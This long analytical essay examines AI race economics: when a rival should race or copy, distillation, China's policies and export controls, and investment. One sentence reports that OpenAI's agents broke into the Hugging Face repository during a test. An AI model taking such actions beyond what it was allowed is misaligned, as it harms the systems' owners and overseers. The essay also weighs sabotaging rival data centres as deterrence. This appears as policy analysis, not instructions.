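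A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new discoveries in it, however valuable they are. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and give two reasons for it. The firm no longer understands the field well enough to notice when an advance matters, so it sees no reason to return. Even if it does notice, returning costs more than staying would have, because each advance builds on the ones it missed. Hiring helps only partly, because newcomers take time to learn how the firm works and the firm needs its own experts to make use of what they know.

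A rival's own frontier research makes copying easier for that rival. If it gives up this research because copying is easy, copying may not stay easy. This effect is the reverse of one of the usual links, in which racing makes copying harder because it prompts the leader to guard its models.

Copying a breakthrough can be cheaper than racing for it but still raise a rival's total costs, because its researchers fall behind and the next breakthrough becomes harder to copy. Suppose there are two breakthroughs in a row, and a rival is certain to succeed if it races for the first. Racing costs 100 but keeps up its skills, so it can copy the second in six months for 80, bringing the total to 180. If it copies the first for 80 instead, copying the second takes 12 months and costs 140, bringing the total to 220. It can't justify racing for the second either, because its chance of winning has fallen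 below the required 71 percent.

Instead of racing or only waiting, the rival can do research just to keep its skills current. It should be willing to pay up to 60 for this, since copying the second breakthrough costs 80 with good researchers and 140 without them. Outsiders would find this hard to tell from racing, because a country might train large models and publish original work at the frontier without planning to make the breakthrough first.

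Absorptive capacity can also help a rival that races and loses to copy the winner faster. The earlier calculation assumed that it would copy as slowly as a rival that had never raced. Suppose instead that an outsider would need 12 months to copy the breakthrough, but a rival that had raced and lost would need only six. Copying after a loss then costs 80 instead of 140, so the rival races if its chance of success is above 50 percent, rather than 71 percent.

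The effect may even be strong enough to make easy copying a reason for more research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, show that firms can do more research when competitors can learn from it, although economists had traditionally assumed they would do less. A firm has to do research to learn from its competitors, and the more they discover, the more there is to learn. This works only if learning takes expertise. If anyone can use the outside knowledge, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to learn, according to the 1990 paper. In AI, downloading an open-weight model takes little of the expertise needed to rebuild a secret training method.

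### Close rivals and distant ones

A rival can also gain more from copying when it is further behind. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), Aghion and Jaravel use an equation in which a country grows through its own innovations and through copying, as Nelson and Phelps described it. In this equation, the same copying effort produces nine times as much growth for a country at 50 percent of the frontier's productivity as for one at 90 percent.

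A successful copier therefore has less and less reason to keep copying, while its chance of winning a race presumably improves. A country could sensibly copy for years and then start racing, even if its ambitions hadn't changed.

A country that is too far behind may be unable to copy at all. Aghion and Jaravel describe models in which a country further behind the frontier needs more skilled workers to catch up, so the disadvantages of being behind can outweigh the advantage of having more to copy. They also report that stronger competition encourages innovation in industries near the frontier but can reduce it in those that lag.

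Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, build a model in which a laggard must catch up with the leader and compete neck and neck before it can take the lead. Copying is then the first stage of racing, so a rival's copying reveals little about what it will do once it has caught up. In the published version, Aghion and colleagues (2001) find that a little imitation almost always makes neck-and-neck competition more frequent.

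### Acting on guesses

A rival has to estimate its chance of winning a race, how long copying would take and how much each month's delay would cost. Suppose it is sure to win if it races and could copy in six months, but doesn't know how fast takeoff will be. Each month behind costs 10 if takeoff is slow and 20 if it is fast, and the total cost of waiting is 80 if takeoff is slow and 140 if it is fast. The rival should race if it thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is more than one in three, even if it thinks a slow one is more likely. If its chance of winning is only 80 percent, it should race only if it is more than 75 percent sure that takeoff will be fast.

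A mistaken guess about a rival can start a race. The United States began work on the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that whether more openness calms a race depends on how much a small lead matters. In their model, two states divide their effort between performance and safety, and the better performer is more likely to win. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If one state's performance is 0.5 higher, its chance of winning is 62 percent when *m* is 1 and over 99 percent when *m* is 10.

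When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when they are private, except in very decisive races. A fast takeoff would probably be such a race, since a small lead could soon become a large one. Publishing accurate measurements of the gap could then discourage a distant rival but alarm a close one.

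Secrecy causes a different problem when both sides would like to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms for which advancing raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. They eventually stop if each can see at once when the other has stopped, but if the news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm that stopped first would lose ground until its rival noticed, and the danger would keep growing in the meantime.

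The choice to race also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, both always race to disaster. With an intermediate amount, they may either stop at once or race. Better monitoring can make things worse in the intermediate case, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news rather than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only if detection is faster still.

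*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the cooperative outcome, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, but a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The laggard's racing adds no danger because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. A delay between developing a capability and revealing it undermines cooperation, since a firm can use the delay to build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Leading AI developers already keep some models to themselves for weeks or months.

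Neither model lets a firm copy its rival. A firm that could copy would probably lose less by stopping first, because it could cheaply regain some of the lost ground.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company competing against one rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and immediately earned them more points. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

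The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60 percent, and people's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers then found was that players followed their opponents. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

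The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that ignores what the players had just done, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead.

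The prize may also explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. Even in the most dangerous group, the risk of a setback is then only 10 percent, because the other eight choices are Safe. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying Safe and sharing the prize. In a real race, the reward for a half-step lead might be much smaller.

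Players in the experiment couldn't wait and copy, so it can't show whether laggards would prefer to do that. It suggests that a rival may respond more to what its competitor has just done than to a careful estimate of the risk. If governments behave the same way, one side's decision to race could lead the other to race even when such an estimate favours waiting.

### Sabotage as a third option

A rival that can neither win nor copy in time might try to stop the leader instead. The best-known proposal for deterring a leader this way is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying the other country's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The leader would hold back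 to avoid an attack.

The race-or-wait model can include sabotage. Suppose an attack costs the rival 30 and has a 60 percent chance of halting the leader, which would spare the rival the whole cost of waiting. The leader retaliates whether or not the attack works. If waiting costs 140, the attack saves the rival 84 on average, so it is worthwhile if retaliation costs the rival less than 54. If waiting costs only 80, the attack saves 48 on average, and retaliation that costs 18 is enough to deter it. Easy copying lowers the cost of waiting, so it makes sabotage less attractive and the threat of it less believable.

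The faster a rival expects AI to progress, the more reason it has to risk a war by attacking the leader, but the less time it has to find out what the leader is doing, recognise the danger and act. In Gan's scenario, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in about three months, so a rival that waited for unmistakable evidence might have only those three months to act.

Detection is a serious weakness of the proposal. A leader can use its best model privately for research, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training the leader's next model. A rival that doubts it will get clear evidence in time has a reason to attack early, perhaps on a false alarm. The leader also has a reason to hide or scatter its data centres, which would make false alarms more likely.

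It is also unclear how much an attack would achieve. Destroying a data centre delays the leader but doesn't erase what its researchers know, and copies of the model's weights may survive elsewhere. If compute is the main constraint on progress, the leader could be held back for years while it rebuilds. If it can make rapid progress with the chips it has left, the attack might gain the rival only a few months, which would be useful mainly if the rival could catch up in that time.

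## How has China responded to the pace of progress and the ease of copying?

The Chinese government has mostly tried to put AI to use and to depend less on foreign technology, while a few Chinese companies try to build frontier models. Since April 2026 both have moved somewhat towards racing, as the leading US models became harder to copy. The race-or-wait account predicts this, but too many things changed at once for the shift to confirm it. A chip shortage can also make a country that wants to race look like one that doesn't.

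### What the state is trying to do

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through industry and public life. One target, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a penetration rate of over 70 percent for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. Another, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, is an "intelligent economy" by 2035. These targets don't require the world's best model, since a factory that uses AI to inspect parts, for example, can usually manage with one that is several months old.

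The same guidelines call for stronger basic models and more computing power. The Communist Party cited AI Plus in its aims for the 2026 to 2030 Five-Year Plan and made scientific and technological self-reliance a goal. A country that fears losing access to foreign chips and models has good reason to build its own even if it is content to trail, so seeking self-reliance does not necessarily mean racing.

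China's chip programme is ambiguous in the same way. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund can't be a response to DeepSeek's R1, which was released eight months later. A domestic chip industry would also supply phones, cars and weapons, as well as AI.

Parts of the state encourage copying or do it themselves. The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne found that government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

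*China's AI Policies*, by Fu, Yakefu and Trevellin, describes the central government as coordinating a more distributed set of companies and institutions than the US has. Because the government doesn't decide everything, a company can race while the ministries concentrate on factories.

### What the companies are trying to do

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's main goal in February 2025, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has stated the same goal since the company began. Such statements are easy to make and help to attract researchers and investors. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is better evidence of this goal because training a model of that size is expensive.

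Other companies seem to have been waiting, though mostly for another Chinese company. In early 2026, people at Chinese labs told AI Proem off the record, for *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that many labs started from DeepSeek's open models and concentrated on the later stages of training. One person said that months of a lab's own experiments could produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The race-or-wait account predicts this behaviour, because when a competitor gives away a good model, copying costs almost nothing and the wait may be short.

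Some of the delay apparently came from contracts. The newsletter's sources said that a leading US lab might pay $10 million for a set of expert-labelled training data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs could then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If so, a Chinese lab's delay depends partly on when a data vendor is free to sell, and faster progress at the frontier wouldn't lengthen that part of it.

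These accounts are second-hand, and AI Proem warns that they leave out much original engineering. They also fit Kimi K3 badly. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the largest open-weight model, had 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is much larger than anything DeepSeek had published, so Moonshot must have done much of the training itself. Either Moonshot had stopped waiting by the summer or it had never waited as much as these accounts suggest.

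Large technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have less need to wait for outside data or money, because their other businesses can provide data and fund research. They also have more ways to profit from AI that is good but not the best, for example in shopping, advertising and cloud services. This makes it hard to tell from their budgets alone whether they are racing.

### How much China spends

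China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States in May 2025, by Segal's figures. Company budgets show a similar difference. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In the same month Amazon said it expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, most of it on AI. The difference between start-ups was more than tenfold in Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with two Chinese labs.

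The sums have since grown. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek, which began with money from its founder's hedge fund, was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, put the reported total at $15 billion, from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Either amount would make this one of the largest private funding rounds of any AI company. The round suggests that at least one independent lab now intends to spend on roughly an American scale, if it can get enough chips.

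### What changed after DeepSeek-R1

R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. This gave Beijing less reason to race, because copying looked quick. But R1 also showed that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier, which made a race look more winnable.

In the race-or-wait account, a rival has more reason to wait if copying is quick and more reason to race if it has a better chance of winning. The account therefore doesn't clearly predict what a rival will do when it learns at the same time that both are true.

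China's companies and government did some of each. Within five weeks of R1's release, Alibaba named AGI as its goal and announced its spending plan. Baidu opened its models, and in August the State Council issued its guidelines for AI Plus. But the government had announced AI Plus in March 2024, and Alibaba had presumably been working on its budget before R1 came out, so the timing is weak evidence of a response.

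The lasting change was in how Chinese developers distributed their models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes how, over most of two years, China got users around the world to depend on cheap, open models. By April 2026, according to Fudan University, developers had built more than 113,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, compared with 27,000 based on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, much less than similar US models. A country that expected a decisive breakthrough soon would have less reason to give its models away, although a company might do so anyway to win customers.

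### What changed after Mythos Preview and the US measures

The spring of 2026 should be a better test because Anthropic withheld a major model. With no public model to distil, a rival gains less by waiting, and one that can still do its own research has more reason to race. But the United States was also acting against copying at the time.

| Date in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (7 April); the White House issues a memo on distillation (23 April) | DeepSeek previews V4 (24 April) |
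| June to early July | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using two AI models, then lifts an order on Anthropic's models | |
| July | Officials raise distillation at talks in Chengdu | Moonshot releases Kimi K3; regulators discuss limits on transferring AI abroad |
| September | Security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation; the two governments set up an AI dialogue | The two governments set up an AI dialogue |
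| October | | DeepSeek raises money; the government proposes export controls |
| November | Washington announces further chip restrictions; Trump and Xi meet | Trump and Xi meet |

The most direct evidence of a response is in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report. It says that the hacking ability of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. The race-or-wait account predicts this response to a model that rivals can't copy. But Mythos Preview was also a sign of fast progress and a new military danger, and either could have prompted the same effort.

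Kimi K3 is probably not part of this response. Moonshot released it 14 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but a long training run can take about three months, and Moonshot also had to design and test the model, so it probably started work before the announcement. DeepSeek's fundraising came later and is more likely to be part of the response, but its investors may have had many other reasons to invest.

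The US measures against distillation began 16 days after the Mythos announcement. The White House memo told agencies to help companies share information about those copying their models and to seek ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The day before, a House committee had approved several export-control bills, including one against the theft of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information on suspected copying. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

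In June the Commerce Department went further and barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. A later issue reports that by 6 July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main models, apparently the same order. If so, the ban lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to show much about how a rival would respond to a permanent one.

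Anthropic's reports on the summer showed that Chinese companies kept distilling. AsiaOne reported that at the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments.

Fudan University makes the Chinese case at more length and accuses Washington of a double standard. It says nobody saw a security threat when researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained early models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on the output of OpenAI's models. It also points out that the US company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The second comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude without permission and says the Chinese companies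 used fraudulent accounts.

On 8 September, three US security agencies issued the advisory, in which they call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them, so the charge covers both independent labs and large companies. One US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. If that is right, withholding models would slow China down and leave it a weak competitor. People familiar with the Chinese companies say distillation is one factor among several, in which case the companies could continue without it and might do more research of their own.

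A Chinese-language source and an industry source both favour the second view. Fudan University expects the measures to raise training costs and reduce the supply of good synthetic data at first, then to push developers into more basic innovation. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, mostly for the independent labs, and suggests that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University raised a similar concern in November 2024. After training a Qwen model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, the team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. This is close to Cohen and Levinthal's idea that a firm which only copies may lose the ability to do anything else.

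### Why would a follower restrict its own exports?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents, chip design and the fast links that join chips into large clusters. China has technology to guard because it leads many other countries and its open models are among the best that anyone can download. It still trails the United States, though, and followers usually benefit from openness.

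Stan describes the draft rules, using a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. China would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data, and of powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict other models that pass any of three thresholds:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute
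- more than 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

Restricted models could still reach foreign customers through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology that a company has already published would be exempt. In the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Rong (2026) examines how the controls affect Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max escape the controls, but ERNIE 5.0 doesn't because it is closed.

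The draft would therefore do little to stop foreigners from copying models that China has already released, so it matters mainly for future ones. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. The Straits Times concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can. The government can therefore keep spreading Chinese AI while that is useful and start withholding it later.

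The controls may be partly a response to Kimi K3, but they also have an older cause. On 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced the model, the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting Chinese companies about tighter controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to AsiaOne, the discussions covered China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The older cause is the attempted sale of Manus, a start-up that made a popular AI agent. Manus moved from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Rong says the case played an important part in shaping the new controls. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) also reports that the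 proposals would target foreign purchases of Chinese start-ups.

So the controls may reflect a general wish to keep valuable companies and technology at home, rather than an expectation that AI will improve itself. Governments have also protected silk, porcelain and jet engines.

### Do the talks show that Beijing expects fast progress?

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This is some evidence that Beijing takes the possibility of sudden danger seriously, since a government that saw AI as another 5G would have little need for such a channel.

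But AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. It had already become good enough at hacking to worry both governments, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a test. Even if AI stopped improving, the need to prevent a misunderstanding over an incident like that would justify a hotline.

The November meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen added little detail. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

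A follower may also want talks for reasons unrelated to its forecast. Limits on the most advanced AI would hold back the leader more, and talks might help China resist export controls. China also has a wider diplomatic interest. Li's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that on 17 July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. A government could have all these motives whether it expected a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

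### Is China unwilling to race, or unable?

A country that wants to race but can't get enough chips behaves much like one that would rather follow. Both train fewer large models than the leader and try to save compute. Distillation suits both. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it is attractive because developers can pay for one expensive answer from a US model and use it repeatedly. Open release also suits both, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let them run the model on their own chips.

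Liang told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. If this is true of the other labs, their low spending reflects how many chips they can buy and is weak evidence about their ambitions. A shortage can also make a rival prefer to wait, because it lowers the chance of winning. The effect of looser export controls depends on what China would do with more chips. If it wants to race but can't, looser controls would produce a much stronger competitor at the frontier. If it doesn't want to race, they would mostly help it put AI to use.

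Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a company seems equally likely to be short of chips or to have chosen to follow. If each explanation would lead to low spending 90 percent of the time, observing low spending doesn't change their probabilities. But if a company short of chips would break export rules with probability 40 percent, and one that had chosen to follow would do so with probability 10 percent, proof of a violation would raise the chance that the company was short of chips from 50 percent to 80 percent.

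| What to look for | If China is short of chips | If China has chosen to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices | Companies pay far above the normal price | Prices stay close to normal |
| Use of existing chips | A large share goes to research and training | Most serve customers |
| Effect of looser controls | Larger training runs soon follow | Most extra chips go to existing products |
| Response to a breakthrough abroad | Labs continue their own attempts | Labs wait for something to copy |

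Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot broke US export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) notes that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the claim. If the claim is true, it would suggest that Moonshot wanted more compute than it could legally get. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which also favours the view that these labs are doing serious research with limited compute.

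The Chinese state, by contrast, does not seem to be rushing to reach superintelligence. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry would probably have accepted every chip on offer. This one seems to have preferred to protect demand for Chinese chips, although the Nvidia chip was a weakened model and officials may have feared that it wasn't secure. The labs may therefore be short of chips partly because the government is patient.

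The chip restrictions that Washington announced on 16 November 2026 will provide another test of whether Chinese labs are holding back by choice. If they already use every advanced chip they can get, their largest training runs should become smaller or less frequent once stockpiles run down, unless domestic chips fill the gap. If they are holding back, they should be able to move chips from other uses and carry on much as before.

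## Do copying and rivalry change the speed of the frontier?

Rivalry probably speeds up progress at the frontier, because a company that stops improving its models soon loses customers. Easy copying could speed up progress or slow it down overall. It lowers what a developer can earn from a breakthrough, but it also gives a leader more reason to fear slowing down. So far, easy copying hasn't stopped record investment in AI.

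### Why copying might discourage investment

Sullivan and Feldman expect private investors to invest less when others can soon copy a breakthrough. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a rival releases an equally good copy, and nothing after that. The developer needs a lead of five months to recover its costs. If the copy arrives after four months, the developer loses $200 million, and investors who expect this won't fund the model.

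An established developer may still have to invest to keep its customers. If it would lose $300 million in profit from its existing business without a new model, it is better off building one at a loss of $200 million. Copying can therefore make frontier research less profitable but still leave companies with good reason to do it.

### How quickly models lose value

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how long a model keeps earning revenue. It uses weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models with a tiny change to their code. The typical frontier model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96 percent within a year.

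Zhang and colleagues studied 28 frontier models that were still on sale after a year and worked out where their lost share had gone. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of it. Newer models from the same developer took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, and price cuts made almost no difference.

These figures measure competition in general, of which copying is only a part. The "other developers" include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete with one another at the frontier. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than large companies with long contracts. A model that loses share in a growing market can still earn a lot of money. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so the median model's revenue fell by only 8 percent. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue,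 the fall would have been 67 to 78 percent.

A developer still has to earn its money back quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model with a 60 percent profit margin must reach annualized revenue of about three times its development cost within about a month of launch. For a $1 billion training run, that is about $3 billion a year.

Developers reuse data, methods and partly trained models in later versions, so part of what investors pay for outlasts any one model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead takes 12 to 17 months to halve. A series of models can therefore be profitable even if each one loses its value within months.

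The same study contains evidence for both effects of competition on investment. A developer with 27 percent of the market would lose about 87 percent of its share within a year if it stopped releasing models, which gives it a strong reason to continue. But as rivals improve, the same improvement adds less to a developer's profits, which supports Sullivan and Feldman's argument. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate which effect is larger.

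### What distillation costs a leader

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market with one incumbent and one competitor. The competitor buys answers from the incumbent's model and trains a copy on them. More answers improve the copy, with diminishing returns, but it never surpasses the original. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality.

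Suppose, using the numbers from one of their examples, that an incumbent would earn 100 with no competitor, and that training data from elsewhere costs five times as much as the incumbent's answers. Under their formulas, a competitor that buys the outside data cuts the incumbent's earnings to about 24. One that distils cuts them to about 11, including what it pays the incumbent for the answers. Distillation roughly halves what the incumbent would earn against a competitor using outside data, but most of the loss comes from having a close competitor at all.

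Real losses should be smaller than in the example, where the copy can come very close to the original, customers switch freely, and the incumbent can't change its price. An incumbent can also respond by training a cheaper model of its own on data it already has. Sen and colleagues show that if releasing that model costs little enough, a copier can't make a profit and stays out of the market. But they keep the quality of the incumbent's best model fixed, so their results can't show whether copying would make the incumbent invest less in a better one.

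### How investors reacted to two Chinese models

Share prices give some idea of how much harm investors expect from copying. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared price changes over a few days around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
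| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies suffered most. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost $15, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less. Taboga thinks investors saw it as another supplier at roughly the existing price. That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses.

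If investors had expected copying to ruin the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost much of their value after Kimi K3's release. Neither company was listed on a stock exchange at the time, but futures linked to their expected share prices traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. These fell by 5.0 percent for OpenAI and 1.8 percent for Anthropic, though such small markets are a poor guide to investors' expectations.

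The other figures are also hard to interpret because both periods fell in an earnings season. In July, chip stocks were also already falling, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes.

Spending is better evidence, and it kept rising. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so R1 did not reduce demand for chips. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest US cloud companies to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of over $500 billion for 2026. Chinese models were only months behind when the companies made these plans.

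### Why investment kept rising

One explanation is that a lead of a few months is very valuable in a market that grows this fast. Between January 2025 and July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64 to 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, but the weekly traffic to these models still grew almost fortyfold.

A copied model also doesn't come with the reliable service, software tools and accountability that customers pay for. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Cloud companies spend most of their money on data centres and chips, which can run whichever models are best, including copied ones. That investment is therefore less exposed to copying than money spent training a particular model.

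Another explanation is that investors are betting on a lead that will grow. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and expects to earn $8 billion before rivals copy the results. A 2 percent chance of a permanent lead worth $100 billion would let it break even. Investors who expect a fast takeoff might therefore accept years of losses.

We could tell which explanation is right if copying began to reduce the leaders' revenue. Developers that rely on current earnings would cut their spending, while those betting on a takeoff would continue for as long as they could raise money. Revenue has grown so quickly that no developer has had to make this choice. It is also possible that developers would have spent even more if copying had not discouraged them.

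### Why rivals hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models why labs might move much faster than they would if they set their speed jointly. Three equal labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, the labs complete the takeoff in 18 months when each decides for itself, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest.

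Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. At the racing pace, this total would fall by 8.3 percentage points if all three labs took one more month. A lab that waits a month loses 0.25 percent of what it hopes to gain, and if it slows down alone, it achieves only a third of that reduction. If nothing else mattered, each lab would therefore accept a delay that, if taken by all three, would lower the total by more than 0.75 points. The 8.3-point reduction exceeds this threshold, so the labs should slow down, and in the model only the contest for the prize prevents it.

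However, the 18 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that pace, then uses the model to estimate how far a common rule would slow a race of that intensity. The rule would cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to about 6 percent. If the chance at full speed were only 25 percent, the contest would matter less. Removing the contest would then close 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90 percent in the main case.

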